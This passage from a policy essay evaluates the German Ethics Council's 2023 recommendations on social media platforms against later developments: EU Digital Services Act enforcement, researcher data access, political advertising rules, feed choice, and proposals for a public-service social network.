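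A platform can cite trade secrets to delay or change a request for internal data, but not simply to refuse it. It has 15 days to object that access would seriously endanger confidential information. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the authority decides. According to the Act's preamble, commercial interests should not lead to the refusal of data that the research needs. On this point, the 2022 wording was already better than the Council's verdict suggests. In November 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed Amazon's claim that several of the Act's duties, including researcher access, violated its fundamental rights.

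The procedure also follows recommendation 4, that safeguards should depend on context. The authority sets conditions for each project and can require researchers to analyse sensitive data in a secure environment.

The Commission did not adopt the detailed rules for access to internal data until 2 July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. The rules took effect that October, more than two and a half years after the Council's opinion. They limit access to projects on systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, while the Council also wanted access for other topics of high social relevance.

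Researchers had difficulty getting public data from X (formerly Twitter). On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, in what eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* calls the first non-compliance decision under the Act. The Commission objected to X selling blue checkmarks without a meaningful identity check, to its deficient archive of advertisements, and to its treatment of researchers. X restricted who was eligible for access, reviewed applications slowly and set tight quotas, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. These obstacles undermined research into several systemic risks, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

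In its decision, the Commission also interpreted the law in researchers' favour. Digital Watch reports that platforms may not charge researchers more than they can afford, reject them because of their affiliation or location, or use contracts to forbid scraping (the automated collection of data from web pages). The Commission rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk".

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free data, screen applications faster and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. X has six months to carry out the plan, so full access may come in January 2027, more than three years after the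 duty to provide it took effect.

The courts could still overturn the decision. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) records an action by X.AI Holdings, Elon Musk's AI company, to annul it, and X and Musk have brought separate cases. The United States has applied to support them, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) that the Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend the fine.

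National courts are an alternative, but they can also be too slow. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-governmental organisation, data on the German election campaign. X objected, and in May, after the election, the court dismissed the organisation's application for lack of urgency, though it confirmed that researchers could sue in Germany. The Council was right that access to data was inadequate, but delay and resistance explain this more than a general exemption for trade secrets does.

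### Advertising, profiling and data trading

The Council objected to the invasive handling of personal data, but not to advertising as a source of funding. It wanted researchers to be able to examine how this business model shapes curation. It welcomed a proposed EU law on political advertising, but warned that such rules can also restrict free political debate.

That proposal became Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. Each political advert must carry a label and show who paid for it, how much they paid, and whether it was targeted. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to share for political advertising. They may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or political opinion. Cambridge Analytica's use of data from people who knew nothing about it would break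 these rules.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, complaining that the new rules were unworkable or legally uncertain. Paid microtargeting on their services has therefore shrunk more than the Council asked for, but the Council's warning about free debate also looks justified. Parties now depend more on unpaid posts, whose reach depends on how the platforms rank them. If the ranking favours attacks, as Facebook's seems to have done after its 2018 change, the law may have pushed campaigns towards nastier material. New parties with few followers have also lost a way to buy attention. These effects are plausible but need to be measured.

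For advertising in general, the DSA bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with sensitive data and from profiling minors for advertising. The largest platforms must also keep public archives of their adverts. TikTok has promised to add new adverts to its archive within 24 hours and to show the targeting criteria advertisers chose, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Researchers can use these archives to examine part of the platforms' business model.

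Platforms still use a business model based on data collection and advertising. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital companies, requires them to get users' consent before combining personal data from different services. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between consent and a paid subscription. The Act gives users more control over their data, but as the Council noted in 2023, it does not address the consequences for public debate. In the Council's *Statements anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Ad-hoc-Stellungnahme* (2026), members still attributed a considerable share of online risks to this business model.

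### Should a news feed follow broadcasting rules?

Recommendation 7 concerns companies with a near monopoly over how facts reach the public. The Council wanted the law to make them protect pluralism and minorities and prevent discrimination. Only some members wanted to go further and extend media-law duties of plurality, neutrality and objectivity to platforms' news functions that resemble traditional media. The Council gives Facebook's news feed as an example of a function similar to broadcasting.

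The argument for this extension is that companies with similar influence should have similar duties. Under German law, broadcasters should reflect a range of opinion because broadcasting can shape what people think, and a feed that selects news for millions can do the same. Elected lawmakers would also set the principles of selection, which companies now set according to their commercial interests. The Council's full text suggests that such rules could protect freedom of expression without endangering democratic culture.

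The main objection to requiring neutral feeds is free speech. Broadcasters choose their programmes and are responsible for them, but most posts come from private individuals, who are entitled to be partisan. To make a feed neutral, a platform might have to demote lawful opinions because too many people held them, and a regulator would have to judge whether it had done this correctly. The state would gain indirect influence over political speech, and cautious companies would have another reason to suppress posts.

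It is also unclear whether each feed should be balanced or only the platform as a whole. Balancing each feed would send someone who follows only environmental groups unrequested posts from those groups' opponents, while balancing only the platform could leave every feed one-sided. The members who wanted the extension do not resolve this, and the objection seems stronger than their case.

Current law is narrower. It protects news organisations against arbitrary treatment but does not guarantee users a varied feed. Germany's State Media Treaty, in force since 2020, bars highly influential platforms from systematically discriminating against journalistic content without good reason. The European Media Freedom Act generally gives recognised media 24 hours to respond before a very large platform restricts their content under its own rules. The DSA makes media pluralism part of the yearly risk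 assessment.

Germany has little room to go further on its own. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2023 that a member state may not impose general duties of this kind on online services based in another member state. The case concerned Austrian rules, but the ruling also limits Germany because most of the large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

### A choice of feeds, and a pause before sharing

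Recommendation 8 calls for content without personalised curation but does not mention that Article 38 of the DSA already required the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. Such a feed need not be chronological. In TikTok's version, an algorithm still chooses the videos, showing ones that are popular locally and around the world.

The Council also wanted the options to be easy to find. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in Amsterdam over this issue. Facebook and Instagram users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps kept returning them to the personalised one. In October 2025 the court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to preserve users' choice, or pay €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

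The law half meets recommendation 8. If platforms let users set the ranking criteria or ask for opposing views, Article 27 requires them to make those options easily accessible, but the law does not require platforms to offer them.

Recommendation 9 proposes prompts that make people pause before they share or reply, for instance by asking whether they have read an article. No law requires them, but several trials suggest that they have modest effects:

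- In 2020 Twitter asked users who were about to retweet an unopened article whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the prompt.
- Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 experiments with almost 27,000 participants in 2022. Reminders to think about accuracy reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10 percent relative to the control group. If 30 in 100 people would have shared a headline, about 27 still would.
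- Matthew Katsaros and colleagues tested a Twitter prompt that appeared when software judged a draft offensive. Users cancelled 9 percent of these drafts and revised 22 percent. Overall, people in the prompted group posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets.

Information about sources, the Council's other suggestion, has worked less well. Kevin Aslett and colleagues had Americans install a browser extension that displayed reliability ratings beside news links. On average, the ratings did not improve their choice of news or reduce false beliefs, though the heaviest readers of unreliable sites shifted to more reliable ones. Prompts are easy to implement and leave the decision with the user, which fits the Council's idea of authorship. But they reach people only when they post, after the platform has ranked the content they see.

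### The Council's line in 2026

The Council took up platform duties again in an opinion on children and young people, published on 11 June 2026. Julia Klöckner, president of the Bundestag, had suggested the subject in October 2025. By the time the opinion appeared, the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats and the Greens had called for a minimum age of 14 for social media. The Council's chair, Helmut Frister, said no to a statutory minimum age in a press release from the German Ethics Council (2026).

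The German Ethics Council's *Protection, Participation and Empowerment of Children and Adolescents in the Digital World* (2026) acknowledges the harm of social media, citing figures from autumn 2025 in which 21.5 percent of Germans aged 10 to 17 reported risky use and 6.6 percent pathological use. But it argues that the danger comes from particular features, such as endless feeds, which platforms could switch off. It adds that children of the same age differ in maturity, and that a ban might drive them to chatbots or other services with similar risks. A ban would also restrict children's participation and their parents' right to decide.

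As in 2023, the Council places the main responsibility on providers and wants better access for researchers. It also expands on recommendation 8 by proposing that users be able to configure their own filters, including with software from other companies.

However, the Council now demands more of platforms. In 2023 it wanted them to offer the option of an unpersonalised feed. It now wants services that children can freely use to avoid profiling and algorithmic feeds altogether. It also wants a ban on features that encourage excessive use, for adults as well as children. It still worries about overblocking, but considers AI tools justified for identifying content harmful to children if they meet quality standards and support human moderators.

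The Council's view of the DSA has also changed. It now mainly wants the authorities to enforce the Act and use their powers consistently, but it also wants the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors to become binding law. It wants new duties for platforms to come from the EU, because the Act leaves member states little room to impose their own. The Act still does not cover most chatbots, and the Council recommends separate European rules for them.

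Enforcement alone may not achieve the general ban the Council wants. Enforcement relies on Articles 34 and 35, which require each platform to assess and reduce its own risks but do not list forbidden features. The Commission would have to establish a ban case by case, as it has begun to do with Meta and TikTok, and each company could challenge the result in court. A ban that applied to every platform at once would probably need new legislation.

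## Should Europe build a public alternative to commercial platforms?

All of these rules leave online debate on platforms that a few companies own. In its tenth and last recommendation on public communication, which is only three sentences long, the Council writes that it would be worth considering ("Zu erwägen wäre") a European digital communication infrastructure under public-service responsibility, alongside the private networks. A public-service operator would be run under public law for the public interest, independent of both state and market, and would have no commercial interest in keeping people on the platform for as long as possible.

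The Council clarifies that it does not want public radio and television to expand onto yet another digital platform. It suggests that a public foundation could run the service, to keep it at a sufficient distance from the state.

The Council is just as tentative about the idea elsewhere in the chapter. It says that such an infrastructure "could" contribute to democratic culture, but leaves open whether it would solve the problems the chapter describes. The Council recommends only that the idea be explored, whereas most of its other recommendations set out what companies or lawmakers should do.

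The Council hopes that a public service would give users an alternative, and that its diversity of opinion, protection of minorities and seriousness would push private companies to become more compatible with democracy. It does not explain how a good example would put pressure on companies. Companies usually copy a rival when they are losing users to it, and in that case the public service would influence them only if it first attracted their users. But even a small public network, if it were good, could show regulators that a feed without profiling works in practice, and companies would then find it harder to call a requirement to offer one unworkable.

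The proposal leaves out what it would cost, who would appoint the foundation's board, who would moderate, and how to attract people away from networks that are valuable because so many people already use them. It also leaves unclear whether "infrastructure" means a finished social network with its own app or a shared technical layer of accounts, storage and protocols on which others build apps.

The idea predates the Ethics Council's 2023 opinion. Ulrich Wilhelm, then chair of ARD, the association of Germany's regional public broadcasters, called for a European platform in 2018. In 2021 more than a thousand people, including Jürgen Habermas, signed a manifesto for a "public service internet".

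### One network or many projects?

*Digitalisation and Democracy* (2021), a report cited in the first footnote of the Council's chapter, took a different route. Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, wrote it with two other academic bodies. Judith Simon, who led the Council's working group, is the first listed author of the German edition, *Digitalisierung und Demokratie* (Simon, Kreuter and colleagues, 2021).

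The academies want the government to spend at least six years funding new forms of digital participation, including alternative platforms, non-profit and local journalism, and civic groups that build tools for taking part in public life. They do not propose a single public network. They argue that established platforms are tied to their business models and may not support formats that earn less. The long funding period is meant to give projects time to develop from prototypes into permanent services, which short grants often fail to do. The academies also want users to help develop the platforms from the start.

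Funding many projects means that a few can succeed even if most fail, but it also divides users among services that each need many of them. A single network avoids this problem but makes the whole effort depend on one design.

The two reports also differ on public broadcasters. The academies want to widen the broadcasters' online remit and lift the ban on "press-like" content (online text that resembles a newspaper's). The Council wants its infrastructure to be distinct from broadcasting.

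### What the broadcasters are building

Germany has since given its public broadcasters the task of building a public alternative, through a reform of the State Media Treaty, the agreement among the sixteen federal states that governs broadcasting. The reform took effect on 1 December 2025. Kalbhenn (2026) describes its requirements in *Wege zu einer gemeinwohlorientierten digitalen Medienordnung*, a study for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Social Democrats. For the first time, ARD (the association of regional broadcasters), ZDF (national television) and Deutschlandradio (national radio) have to create online spaces for debate that are free of discrimination and hate. These may include comment sections, citizens' dialogues, votes and material from users. The broadcasters are also to share a technical platform, which a joint subsidiary would develop and run, and to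 connect it with outside partners.

The treaty sets no deadline for founding that subsidiary. The broadcasters have until the end of 2026 to review their cooperation and until the end of 2027 to adapt their plans for online services. The commission that assesses their finances welcomed a joint company in 2024 but warned that setting it up would add costs at first. Extra money is hard to get. That same year, the states failed to adopt the 58-cent rise in the monthly household fee that the commission had recommended.

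An expert report that ZDF's administrative council published in April 2025 comes closer to what the Ethics Council had in mind. As Kalbhenn summarises it, broadcasters should build an open communication space step by step with private and civic partners, using open-source software and open interfaces by default.

The most advanced project is the Public Spaces Incubator, which began in 2023. Its first members were ZDF and the public broadcasters of Canada, French-speaking Belgium and Switzerland, working with New_ Public, an American non-profit (New_ Public, *Public Spaces Incubator unveils innovative concepts for better online public conversations*, 2024). The partners design tools for conversation on the broadcasters' own websites and apps. By October 2025 the project had six broadcasters and was testing some of the tools in public (European Broadcasting Union, *Fostering Civic Discourse*,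 2025).

Such tools may well improve the discussion under a ZDF documentary, but they do not give people a place to follow friends, local clubs or politicians. heise online's *re:publica 25*, a report from a digital conference in Berlin, describes a cautious approach in which ARD and ZDF first want to win viewers back to their own platforms and then work out how to open these to outside creators and institutions. They are also examining whether their services could connect to the Fediverse, a network of independent servers that exchange posts. D64 (2026), a German association for digital policy, welcomed the incubator in a statement on ZDF's online plans but found some of those plans too timid.

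### Networks with many operators

A German developer released Mastodon, the best-known service in the Fediverse, as free software in 2016. Anyone can run a Mastodon server, and each operator sets the rules for the accounts on it. When someone on a Hamburg server follows an account on a Lyon server, the Lyon server sends that account's new posts to the Hamburg server, much as email providers pass on messages. The main feed is chronological and carries no advertising, so Mastodon already meets the Council's condition that the operator should not try to maximise the time people spend on the platform.

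Mastodon has not drawn many people away from the large platforms. It had about 2.5 million monthly users in early December 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but only about 1.4 million by late January 2023. Many people who had a strong reason to leave Twitter joined Mastodon but did not stay.

In April 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, opened EU Voice, a Mastodon server for EU institutions. It closed the server in May 2024 because it could not find another EU body to take it over, even though EU Voice hosted only institutional accounts and was far smaller than anything the Council proposes.

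A newer group of projects uses the AT Protocol, the open standard behind the American network Bluesky. The protocol separates a person's account from the app, so users can move their posts and contacts to another host, and different apps can show the same network. Eurosky's *The social internet, rebuilt in Europe* presents a European initiative that offers such accounts, an app called mu and tools for publishers. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open technology in the public interest, has recognised Eurosky's identity platform. Eurosky says that more than 500 news outlets are "waiting to be claimed", meaning that it has prepared profiles that the outlets have yet to claim.

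W Social, a Swedish start-up, also uses the AT Protocol and promises verified users and data hosted in Europe, according to its *The European social network for verified humans*. It announced its network in January 2026 and began opening it to the public in June, at first by invitation, according to Digital Journal's *W marks the X-spot* (2026). EU institutions moved their Bluesky accounts there. Rossini's *W Social, Public Institutions and the Theater of European Digital Sovereignty* (2026) objected that these institutions were calling for digital sovereignty and open software, yet had chosen a private, for-profit network that had quietly stopped publishing its source code.

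The other complaint is that new users have to pass a passport check, which Reuter (2026) considers a bad idea in *Warum W Social mehr kalter Kaffee als heißer Scheiß ist*. Such checks hinder bots, which worry the Council because people who cannot tell humans from machines may lose trust in debate. But the checks may also deter people who need anonymity to speak safely, creating another chilling effect. W Social is European, but its owners run it for profit, so it is not a public-service platform in the Council's sense.

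Public money has mostly gone into the software underneath such networks. Kalbhenn lists Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which invests in basic open-source technology, and the Dutch foundation NLnet, which supports decentralised tools with EU funds. In 2025 Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands also founded a consortium for "digital commons", using a legal form the EU created in 2022 for joint digital projects. This lets governments build shared infrastructure across borders, but none of them has committed to building the network the Council describes. Kalbhenn considers the existing media projects scattered and underfunded, and would rather expand open services that work than start more pilots.

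### Would people use it?

If a random 1 percent of the population joins a new network, a person with 200 online contacts who also joins will find about two of those contacts there. Friends tend to move together, so the real number may be higher, but most people would still have a good reason to stay on their current platform.

Telecompaper's *European social network eYou tops 75,000 users in first 6 weeks* reports that nearly half of the commercial newcomer's registered users were active each month. The threshold for the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act is about 1,200 times eYou's number of monthly active users. eYou also advertises that its users spend 45 minutes a day on the platform and log in nearly eight times. A public operator following recommendation 10 would have to ignore such engagement figures, which its competitors use to measure success.

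A public platform without engagement-based ranking would be at a real disadvantage, as the shorter visits in the chronological-feed experiment suggest. Kalbhenn accepts that a public service should not imitate feeds that rely on emotion, and says it must therefore be attractive and easy to use. He also warns that national projects may remain separate while their competitors operate worldwide.

He proposes to counter the pull of large networks by connecting with other services, so that people can switch without losing their contacts. This works well when both services are willing; eYou, for instance, has opened its platform to Bluesky. But the approach doesn't help someone whose friends are all on Instagram unless Instagram cooperates or the law requires it to.

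The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to exchange messages with smaller ones that ask, and in November 2025 Meta announced the first two such connections for WhatsApp. The Act has no such duty for social networks, though it requires the Commission to examine whether to add one. Extending the duty would probably help a public network more than any advertising campaign. It would also raise difficult questions about privacy, since users' posts would go to operators they never chose, and about whose moderation rules would apply to those posts.

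### The state, the press and the moderators

The Council raises concerns about state influence when it suggests a foundation. That legal form offers little protection on its own, because a government that appoints the board or renews the budget every year can still apply pressure. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others close to the state may fill no more than a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. Germany also funds its public broadcasters through a household fee, outside the government's budget. A European foundation would need comparable protection, perhaps a large endowment, and the Council says nothing about either. Kalbhenn, however, reads the court's decisions as obliging the state to secure diversity of opinion online as well, so leaving the field to a few companies would be a failure of public duty.

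The complaint about unfair competition comes mainly from newspaper publishers, who in 2011 sued over the text in the app for ARD's news programme *Tagesschau*. They argue that broadcasters with guaranteed income should not give away what publishers have to sell. According to the Leopoldina report, an existing test protects competitors well enough. Before a broadcaster starts a major new online service, its supervisory body has to judge whether society needs the service, what it would add to journalistic competition and what it would cost.

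The states largely sided with the publishers and tightened the limits on text, although their reform expressly permits forums, chats and comments. The publishers' argument is weaker against a network for conversation. Such a network would carry no advertising, so it would compete with newspapers for readers' time but not for advertisers' money, and it could send readers to the newspapers' sites.

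Moderation would be harder for a public operator than for a private one in at least one respect, because freedom of expression binds public bodies directly. In November 2022 the Federal Administrative Court ruled on comments that MDR, a regional broadcaster, had deleted from its Facebook page. The court upheld most of the deletions because the rules at the time required comments to relate to the programmes under discussion, and these did not. It found one deletion unlawful because the comment did relate to a programme.

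A general social network has no programme to follow, and its public operator would have to tolerate much that is vile but lawful, while the reformed treaty calls for broadcasters to offer spaces free of hate. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Reform of the State Media Treaty* recommends that public media run their own discussion spaces under journalistic oversight and treat moderation as a core task. That seems feasible for debates that journalists host, but no editorial staff could read every post on a network with millions of users. The operator would again need software, which would have the same trouble with irony and context, though the operator would have no commercial reason to keep its methods secret.

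### A proposal with few replies

Hardly anyone has responded to recommendation 10 directly. Kalbhenn's study covers almost the same subject three years later but does not list the Council's opinion among its references. The German reforms seem to have come from a separate debate about the future of broadcasting. The Council returned to the concentration of power in June 2026, when its *Press release 06/2026* (2026) listed reducing market dominance among the subjects of its recommendations on children and young people.

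The case for a single public rival to Facebook is weak, because such a network would start with almost no users and would concentrate every dispute about state control and moderation in one institution. Public support for open networks has a stronger case, because people could join without losing contacts on connected services, several operators could apply different rules, and no single government would control the whole. But these networks lack organisations that will maintain servers and moderation for decades, as the end of EU Voice showed. A well-endowed foundation of the kind the Council suggests could do this without first having to attract a large share of Europeans.
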